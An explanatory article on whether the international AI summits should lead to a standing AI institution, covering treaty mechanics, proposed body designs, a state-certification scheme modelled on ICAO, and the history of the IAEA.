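# Should an international AI institution follow from the AI summits? Proposals, precedents and forecasts

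## The AI summits and the idea of a standing institution

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, hosted by a different country each time. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and others have followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, together with company executives, researchers and campaigners, and the governments usually publish a joint declaration at the end.

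People have proposed a permanent international body for AI for about as long as the summits have existed. They usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Some would make the summits themselves more permanent, and others would work through the United Nations instead.

### The summit series

| Host | Date | Official title |
|---|---|---|
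| United Kingdom, at Bletchley Park | 1 and 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Republic of Korea with the United Kingdom, in Seoul | 21 and 22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| France, with India as co-chair, in Paris | 10 and 11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| India, in New Delhi | 16 to 21 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit |
| Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair, in Geneva | 21 and 22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit |
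| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | Artificial Intelligence Summit (the name in the announcement) |

The gap between summits has grown each time, from under seven months between the first two to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. Accounts of the New Delhi summit give different dates because the event ran for six days, while its declaration is dated 18 and 19 February.

The Bletchley summit was small and had a narrow subject. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government planned for around 100 participants to discuss two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The summit was about *frontier AI*, which the organisers took to mean general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and equal or surpass the best models of the day. This definition moves with the technology, so models that were at the frontier in November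 2023 are now far behind it.

Later hosts widened the programme, and no official summit title since the first has included the word "safety". The Seoul organisers added innovation and inclusivity to safety, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. France chose five themes, including culture and the future of work, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). India had seven themes. About 600,000 people attended the Indian summit in person, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the Indian government's e-governance division (NeGD).

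The early summits also promoted *AI safety institutes*, government bodies that test AI models and study their risks (some now go by other names). In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to a network of these institutes.

There is no written procedure for choosing a host country. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi and named the United Arab Emirates as the next host, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to an Emirati state news agency report carried by Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, promises a dialogue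 on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss government's delegate for the event, ran the physics laboratory CERN, a permanent international organisation, from 2016 to 2025.

### How a summit differs from a standing institution

A *standing institution* is a body with a lasting mandate, staff and budget that keeps working between meetings. An *intergovernmental organisation* is a standing institution whose members are states, and is usually founded by treaty.

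Political scientists make a similar distinction between formal and informal organisations. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines a formal intergovernmental organisation, such as NATO or the IAEA, as one with at least three member states, a legal agreement among them, and regular meetings organised by an independent secretariat. An informal one, such as the G20, also has at least three member states, and their high-level representatives meet repeatedly on the basis of shared expectations, but it has no treaty or secretariat. Some bodies fall between these ideal types. The Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, and from 2009 the Euro Group had a treaty but no secretariat. The AI summits are close to the informal type.

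The first feature is the **mandate**, the authority to take up certain issues and pursue certain goals. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin School, that a mandate can be implicit but is stronger when the participating countries agree on it openly. The summits' mandate is implicit, which is how a series that began with catastrophic misuse could expand within fifteen months to also cover culture and jobs. A founding treaty would have made that harder, since its parties would have had to agree to the change.

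The summit series has no formal **membership**. The host sends invitations, and a government that attends one year has no obligations the next. Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, but this did not make them members of anything. By contrast, a state joins a treaty organisation through a formal legal act and has a member's duties until it leaves.

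A **secretariat** is the permanent staff that prepares meetings and carries out decisions. For the AI summits, the host country's officials do this work, and then the next host's officials start again. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes a gap in continuity between hosts, with no central secretariat or coordinating body to fill it. Governments sometimes prefer not to have a secretariat. A permanent staff gains expertise and begins to pursue its own aims, and Vabulas and Snidal argue that states choose informal arrangements partly to prevent this. But an independent staff is useful when states need a neutral party, or when each would keep a promise only if it were sure the others were keeping theirs.

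The **budget**, like the secretariat, depends on the host. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland had settled the financing for the Geneva summit the month before the New Delhi summit. An intergovernmental organisation normally collects contributions from its members, so it can pay for work that lasts longer than one host's turn.

As for **legal basis**, the participants in New Delhi described the guidelines and principles they were promoting as "voluntary and non-binding", and did no more than "take note" of most of the initiatives. An organisation founded by treaty can have **powers** that no such text confers, such as making decisions that bind its members, sending inspectors, or penalising members that break the rules. A standing institution may have some of these powers without the others, and many have none, so support for "an international AI institution" is hard to interpret without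 knowing which powers the supporter has in mind.

Velasco and colleagues' 2025 memo described three arrangements between an improvised summit and a treaty organisation: a small working group under the host, a semi-permanent core team that stays on from one summit to the next, and a formal secretariat, independent of the host, inside an existing international organisation. The memo recommended the core team, which would grow slowly enough to avoid "a full-blown bureaucracy". Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), found that the series still relied on an ad hoc secretariat. The core team had not yet been adopted, although the proposal was modest and came from people well disposed to the summits (organisers of earlier ones took part in the workshop behind the original memo).

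### Signature, ratification and entry into force

To found an AI organisation by treaty, governments would have to take several steps, which news reports often treat as one.

Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments then sign it. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to its terms. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a signature authenticates the text and expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process. The signatory's one obligation is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. *Ratification* is the act by which the state consents to be bound, usually by depositing a document with whoever has custody of the treaty. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Some countries call the same act "acceptance" or "approval".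 A state that never signed may be able to join later by "accession", which has the same legal effect.

*Entry into force* is the point at which a treaty becomes law for its parties. Treaties commonly set a threshold for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications. Suppose that forty governments sign a treaty for an AI agency at a summit, and that the treaty needs twenty ratifications. The agency would have no members and would not legally exist until the twentieth ratification, which could take years or never happen.

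### How the idea of an AI agency entered politics

The call for an agency and the plan for a summit both became public within three weeks in the late spring of 2023.

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily,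 and individual countries could then impose them.

They also said the agency should neither decide what an AI may say nor regulate models below the threshold. This threshold exempted everything OpenAI was selling at the time, because they judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies. The exemption may have been self-interested, but the argument for a threshold does not depend on the motive. Altman returned to the idea at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In the remarks AFP quoted, carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), he emphasized coordination and quick response and did not mention inspection.

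Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. Days later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reports that he also said only member states, not the UN's own staff, could create such an agency.

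He made the fuller case on 18 July, when the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it that have little in common. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research but has no authority over emissions. The entity he sketched would combine elements of all three. It would help countries benefit from AI, reduce the risks, pool expertise that governments lacked, and run whatever monitoring the members agreed on.

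Guterres acknowledged that AI would be harder to govern than the nuclear comparison suggests, because powerful models were already in public hands, they can cross borders with hardly a trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies lead the field to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies. For the time being, he proposed only an advisory board. The great powers did not rush to go further. According to *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, China's ambassador supported a central UN role in setting guiding principles, the American deputy ambassador spoke of working together on human rights risks, and the Russian deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all.

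The UK government planned the Bletchley summit separately. None of the five objectives it set for the summit was to found an agency. The closest was a "forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI safety.

### Should, will, and from where

Whether an international AI body *should* exist depends on whether there is a job that national governments, companies and occasional meetings cannot do, and whether a permanent body would do it well enough to justify the money and the loss of national freedom. Whether one *will* exist depends on how governments behave. These questions are easily confused. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) touches on both within a few lines, saying that global cooperation on AI has never been harder or more urgent and that a global treaty is "a distant dream". These views are consistent, since the urgency is a reason to want an institution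 even if the difficulty makes one unlikely. Governments might also found a body that isn't needed, because somebody wants to host it, and give it little to do.

Supporters of an institution disagree about whether it should grow out of the summits. Guterres thought the UN was the ideal place for it because global standards were needed. Velasco and colleagues, in the 2025 memo, saw the summits as a forum dedicated to the most capable AI systems, which the UN did not offer. They proposed a core group of the leading AI countries, with the leading companies taking part. A group that small can probably agree faster, but it excludes most of the world from making the rules.

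An institution could grow out of the summits in several ways. The series might acquire a permanent staff, a summit might open negotiations on a treaty, or something that began at a summit, like the network of safety institutes, might become a separate organisation. Swiss officials appear to be considering the first option. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that, at a workshop in May 2026, they said they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's forums. A secretariat for the summits would count as a standing institution, but it would be very different from the inspectorate that OpenAI described.

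Each of these questions depends on different evidence. Most of the evidence on whether a body should exist consists of arguments about what functions it would serve, which readers can check against the record of older institutions such as the IAEA and the IPCC. Those precedents show how a given design has worked, but they are weaker evidence that AI needs the same design, given the differences that Guterres listed.

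One guide to whether a body will exist is the *base rate*, meaning how often comparable series of meetings have turned into organisations. Vabulas and Snidal found that states generally leave informal bodies informal for long periods, so expectations should start low. What governments say and sign is also evidence, though signing a voluntary text commits a government to little. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support non-binding cooperation even while it opposes formal global structures. Forecasters try to combine this evidence into a probability, which should be read alongside the *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no. A question that requires only signature can end as yes years before one that requires entry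 into force.

To judge whether a standing institution should come out of the summits, we can compare what they have produced since 2023 with what governments have built elsewhere in that time. The UN, for example, now has its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

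## Arguments from function: what an international AI body would do

Most people who argue for an international AI body start from a task and ask who could carry it out. The body is unnecessary if each government can do the task at home, and a summit or treaty may be enough if governments only have to agree on something once. A standing institution makes sense for work that no state can do alone and that has to continue after a summit ends.

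### Tasks that go beyond one government

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the functions an international AI body would perform. Its eleven co-authors included academics as well as staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies such a body would oversee.

Ho and colleagues start from the premise that the risks of AI cross borders. A model is a set of computer files that people can copy, steal or use over the internet, so a country that regulates its own developers strictly is still exposed to models from elsewhere. The risks they had in mind were models helping people to make chemical weapons or carry out cyber attacks, and accidents in systems that people have put in charge of something important.

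A treaty could set a common rule for such models, but the rule would soon go out of date. By some estimates, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four, so many more groups could afford it. A permanent staff could revise the rule as costs fell, whereas governments would have to meet again and agree to change a text adopted at a summit.

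Races are a harder problem, because each state has a reason to break the rule it wants others to keep. In a hypothetical case, two states each choose strict or lax safety rules for their AI companies. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one is lax, its companies pull ahead and it gets 4, while the strict state gets 1. If both are lax, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a state gains one point by being lax, so both choose lax rules and get 2 each instead of 3.

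An international institution could catch a lax state with probability *p* and impose a penalty *c*, such as lost trade. Being lax would still gain the state one point, but it would lose *p* × *c* on average, so being strict would be better for it once *p* × *c* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 4 points, the institution has to catch more than a quarter of violations. A voluntary promise at a summit leaves both numbers close to zero. To raise them, someone has to monitor compliance, and other states have to be ready to act on the findings.

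This example assumes that a state gains by being lax, which may be wrong. If badly tested AI does most of its damage in the country that builds it, getting ahead might be worth only 2.5. A state that expects the other to be strict will then be strict too, so it needs only reassurance that the other will be. Inspectors could provide that, but so might shared test results. How strong an AI body needs to be depends heavily on which description is more accurate.

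Ho and colleagues think safety research may be underfunded because once a good method for testing models is published, every country can use it, including those that paid nothing. Governments also pay for the same work several times over. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, noted that each organisation that takes up AI has to invest separately in machine-learning experts, who are in high demand. A joint body could hire one shared team without needing any authority over states.

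Unequal access seems the weakest reason for a new institution. Few countries can afford to develop the leading models, and companies may neglect the languages and needs of other countries or charge more than they can pay. But access to a model is of limited use without reliable internet, trained people and local businesses able to use it. Development agencies already work on these problems. Ho and colleagues themselves doubted that a new AI body would be a better way to help poorer countries than other development programmes.

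### Four possible bodies

Ho and colleagues grouped the tasks into four bodies, which could be new or could grow out of existing organisations.

| Body | What it would do | Powers | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on benefits and risks | Publishes findings, with no authority over states or companies | Little settled science; political pressure on the experts |
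| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do | Could range from collecting states' own reports to inspecting large data centres | Slow standard-setting; states may refuse to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and share it | Decides who receives its technology | Sharing may spread dangerous abilities; access alone may not help |
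| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint research on making AI safe | Its own staff and computers, and access to companies' models by agreement | Companies may refuse access; it may draw researchers away from them |

The commission is the least demanding of these, and Ho and colleagues considered its goal worthwhile in most circumstances. They modelled it on the IPCC, for which 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers in a recent assessment. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, so a commission might have had to encourage research as well as summarise it.

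The governance organization would have to decide which systems to cover. Billions of people use some form of AI, and most of it needs no international oversight. A threshold could limit coverage to the most advanced models, but it would have to rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the previous year's frontier models were already widely available. The organization would also need to offer members something in return for accepting the rules, possibly access to technology from the collaborative.

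The collaborative's technology is a good reward only if it is powerful, but powerful general-purpose systems are the most dangerous to hand out. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding states that were likely to misuse the technology. This makes sense for security, but it would also leave those states outside the rules.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, put these ideas in a wider setting. They reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them by function into seven models:

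- scientific consensus-building, where the commission belongs
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation, which includes the governance organization
- enforcement of standards or restrictions, which includes it too if it monitors compliance
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research, where the safety project belongs
- distribution of benefits and access, where the collaborative belongs

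Two of the seven have no counterpart among Ho and colleagues' four bodies. The AI summits already do one of these, political consensus-building. Maas and Villalobos use "institution" broadly enough to include informal groups such as the G7 and G20, so the summit series might already count as one.

Emergency response has received much less attention, although it may be the task that periodic meetings suit least. If someone steals a dangerous model a month after one summit, governments can't wait more than a year for the next. Precedents include the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency. Maas and Villalobos found few proposals to do the same for AI, and warned that an international response might come too late once a dangerous system was in use.

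### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a detailed version of the governance organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators.

Civil aviation already works in roughly this way. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets minimum safety standards, but national authorities license the pilots and supervise the airlines. ICAO audits those authorities and publishes the results. The audits cover, for example, a country's aviation laws and how well its officials issue licences and deal with safety problems. If the auditors find that a country may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, they can record a "significant safety concern".

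The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) leaves it to national governments to penalize countries that fall short of its standards. The United States Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign authorities meet those standards, and if one does not, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts a foreign crew licence only if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum. Countries that do badly can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved the safety concern.

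Trager and colleagues' plan for AI would follow the same steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The figures were illustrations, and the computing threshold would need regular adjustment.
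2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator supervises the companies. A state without enough expertise can ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it.
3. The organisation audits the state. It checks that the laws meet the standards and that the regulator is able to enforce them.
4. If the state passes, the organisation certifies it.
5. Certified states restrict trade with uncertified ones. They refuse products that rely on AI from those countries, and they may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

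The organisation could make the trade restrictions in step 5 a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the rules. Trager and colleagues recognised the risk that if a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

Suppose an invented country, Arvania, has two AI developers and a data centre with 4,000 chips. Arvania has copied the international standards into its law word for word. The auditors find that its regulator has six engineers, that it licensed one model without looking at the safety tests, and that nobody can account for 700 of the chips. The auditors give Arvania nine months to fix these problems and offer to send experts. The government has an election coming and does nothing, so Arvania loses its certificate.

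Hospitals in certified countries now have to stop buying Arvanian translation software. A foreign carmaker whose design tools run on an Arvanian model looks for another supplier, and chip exporters cancel their deliveries. The two developers, which had lobbied against a bigger regulator, start lobbying for one. While it hires more engineers, Arvania asks the organisation to monitor both companies. It passes a second audit the following year and gets its certificate back.

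The story ends well because Arvania is small and needs foreign markets. The United States and China have much more to bargain with, since other countries want their models and could lose out by refusing them. AI products are also harder to trace than airliners. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials know which country it came from. But a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which model helped to design it, and people can use foreign software without anything passing through customs. Trager and colleagues accepted that software would be harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

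The plan from Trager and colleagues also presumes that countries have regulators worth auditing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of these governments deal with the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger. Most of the others would therefore need new law to apply a computing threshold. An auditor could still assess results and let each country choose its own method, which is how Trager and colleagues hoped to preserve national freedom.

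The design's strongest feature is probably how it handles secrets. International inspectors inside an AI company might learn how to build its models and pass this on. If national regulators inspect instead, most of the sensitive information stays in the country. States would still have to share some of it, because setting a sensible computing threshold requires knowing how efficient the best training methods have become. A state could recommend a threshold without explaining it, but other states would have less reason to agree.

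In support of the aviation model, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that period, and the figures don't measure how much ICAO contributed. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the great powers' interests coincide more closely in aviation than in AI.

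The plan was for a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the regime's structure within six months. The Bletchley Park summit took place about two months after the plan was published and set no such timetable.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory. Twelve governments founded it in the 1950s to share the cost of machines that most of them could not afford to build alone. Scientists from many countries use its accelerators. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available.

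Ho and colleagues modelled their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and large amounts of computing power, and leading researchers would work there to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies and non-governmental groups could take part alongside governments.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans, some meant to spread the technology and others to restrict it. Among the plans that Maas and Villalobos collected, one by the computer scientist Philipp Slusallek would let data and knowledge flow freely between participants. LAION, an open-source AI group, asked for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. A proposal by Miotti is also for a joint research project, but its purpose is almost the opposite. It would give one secure laboratory a worldwide monopoly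 on the most advanced AI, and the laboratory would release only what it had shown to be safe.

Particle physics research is easier to share than AI research. CERN's members give up little by publishing, because discoveries such as the Higgs boson have no direct commercial or military use. Advanced AI models are commercial products, and they are also *dual-use*, which means the same abilities serve peaceful and harmful purposes. A system that helps chemists find new drugs may also help someone find a poison. A joint AI laboratory would therefore have to keep some of its work secret, perhaps even from some of its members.

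A public AI laboratory would also depend on companies in a way that CERN does not. CERN has its own accelerators, which are among the best in the world, while most of the leading AI systems belong to private companies. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. A public laboratory could spend heavily and still need the companies' permission to study their best models. The companies might refuse for fear that visitors would copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. By hiring the best safety researchers, the laboratory might also take them away from the companies that build the systems.

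Some research avoids most of these problems. As Ho and colleagues note, researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities with access to a model only through an online interface. They can also study the internal workings of older, less sensitive models. A joint laboratory could usefully do this work, although national AI safety institutes could do much of it by cooperating.

### One body or several

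Even if all these tasks need international work, one organisation doesn't have to do them all. The alternative is a *regime complex*, in which several overlapping institutions govern an issue with no single authority above them. Hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment, for example, while world trade is fairly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO).

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared a single international AI body with several separate ones and found that the single body had some advantages. It can be more powerful. The WTO, for example, has so much power that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Separate institutions can also work against one another. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, but it encouraged countries to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which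 are potent greenhouse gases. A single body also costs less to deal with, especially for poor countries and campaign groups that can't send people to many separate meetings.

On the other side, large institutions take a long time to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months, but the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be difficult too, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. Trager and colleagues point out that 52 governments took only about a month in 1944 to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But they did so during a world war and at the American president's invitation, so it is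 hard to draw a general lesson.

A bad design can also be difficult to change, and Cihon and colleagues took this danger most seriously. A weak agency might block a better one, because governments could answer calls for a better one by saying that an agency already existed. They called this "a fate worse than fragmentation". Founders can reduce the risk with a sunset clause, which ends the agency's mandate unless members renew it, or with a modular structure that lets them add parts later. Both are good solutions in principle, but members who benefit from the first design will want to keep it.

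A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But a regime complex has a similar weakness, since rich countries and large companies can send representatives to every meeting and poorer and smaller ones can't. The risk of capture doesn't seem to be a good reason to prefer either arrangement.

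A better argument for having several bodies, each with a smaller agreement, is that a major power can accept some and refuse others. Institutions with strict rules tend to attract fewer members, so including every country in a single institution means relaxing its rules. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

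*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) applies this to technical standards. It rates a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide group high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. A group that includes both the United States and China falls in between on speed and legitimacy. The paper recommends using all three for different purposes. For example, the like-minded countries could set safety thresholds for advanced models, while the group with China could plan responses to incidents. The ratings are only informed judgements, but they explain why one membership list may not suit every task.

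Supporters of a regime complex also expect it to adapt better, because institutions can try different approaches and learn from each other. This sometimes happens, but strong countries can also take a question to whichever forum suits them. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. Separate institutions may eventually merge, but the trade agreements that became the WTO took decades to do so.

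Governments can also manage without a new institution by applying existing law to AI or giving more work to existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos saw strong trends in that direction. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted several institutions instead of "a single, tidy, institutional solution". That prediction has held so far, as the summits now exist alongside UN bodies, the OECD's work and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which governments founded by treaty in Shanghai in July 2026. These institutions may not complement one another. Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone addresses problems that none of them covers.

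### What the UN's advisers chose

António Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, and it started work in October 2023 as the High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024.

The members found a "global governance deficit" and called the case for global governance irrefutable, but they did not recommend an AI agency. The report takes up the idea under its closing reflections on institutional models, outside the seven recommendations. These were:

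- an international scientific panel
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to help countries build up their skills
- a global fund
- a framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect the rest

The choice fits the problems that the members described. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, but none of the 29 in the UN's Western group. Inspectors would not solve that problem, but a forum open to every country might. The members also worried about poor coordination between existing institutions, including those inside the UN, which another large agency could have made worse.

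The UN plan leaves the harder functions largely to national governments. Its scientific panel would publish an annual report and could issue others when new risks appeared. Countries would share information about serious AI incidents voluntarily. The panel, the dialogue and the standards exchange, which are meant to build common understanding and common ground, would not audit states or restrict what companies could build. In its announcement, the UN (2024) called the plan a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", which is close to a regime complex with a small coordinating office. The plan addresses the concerns about access and shared knowledge much better than the concern about races.

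The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, so the advisers' preference for light institutions has had some practical effect. Governments could still add an agency later, but the 2024 report offers little guidance on what powers it should have.

### Why a need is not enough

Arguments from function can identify work that needs doing without showing that a new body would do it well. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", which found that treaties with a trade component did better. That finding gives some support to certification, but it also suggests that an AI body without means of enforcement could disappoint its supporters.

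These arguments also cannot show that states will create the body. In the two-state example, each state gains by being lax, which makes an institution useful but also leads each to want the other to accept inspection while it stays outside. The leading countries have the most to lose from new limits, and the institution would achieve much less without those countries. The WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support. Cihon and colleagues observed that technologically superior states had broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. They wondered whether the problem in AI was geopolitical, in which case a central institution might only add another layer to the dispute.

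Even a modest body can fail without that support. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. It would have had no inspectors and no power to restrict research. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

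## The nuclear precedent: how the IAEA was built and what it can verify

The IAEA eventually had the great-power support that the proposed panel on AI lacked. Governments failed to agree on a much bolder scheme in 1946 and settled for a modest agency in 1957. Its inspectors got most of their present powers later, through a 1970 treaty and a 1997 protocol. Each step depended on conditions that had previously been missing, so the order of events matters, as well as the result, to anyone who wants an IAEA for AI.

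### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The report behind the plan had concluded that inspectors alone could not police nationally run nuclear industries. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

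Researchers still disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In these works, Zaidi and Dafoe blame the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, while Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Both accounts may be right, but the second is more useful for designing an AI agency. If the countries with the best models could keep them while other countries had to accept inspection, the other countries would probably conclude, as the Soviet Union did, that the offer would make the leaders' dominance permanent.

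In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, in which governments would contribute uranium to an international agency that would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up weapons. Three countries had already tested nuclear weapons, so secrecy had failed to stop their spread, and sharing civil technology had become a way to win friends.

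Negotiators adopted the agency's Statute in October 1956. To take effect, it needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so small countries could not create the agency on their own. It entered into force in July 1957.

The Statute combined assistance with inspection. Article II requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance serves no military purpose. A country that received a reactor or fuel through the agency had to let inspectors check how it used them. Both promoters of nuclear power and people who feared the bomb could therefore support the agency.

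The bargain had weaknesses. Eisenhower's pool of uranium came to little because supplier countries preferred to deal directly with their customers. Countries could also misuse the help they received. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Ho and colleagues' plan to share advanced AI with member states carries the same risk of misuse.

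### How inspection grew

The IAEA's early inspectors had little to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that the first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The Soviet Union at first sided with countries that opposed strong safeguards, but changed its position in 1963.

By then both superpowers had reason to fear that nuclear weapons would spread. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China would do so in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

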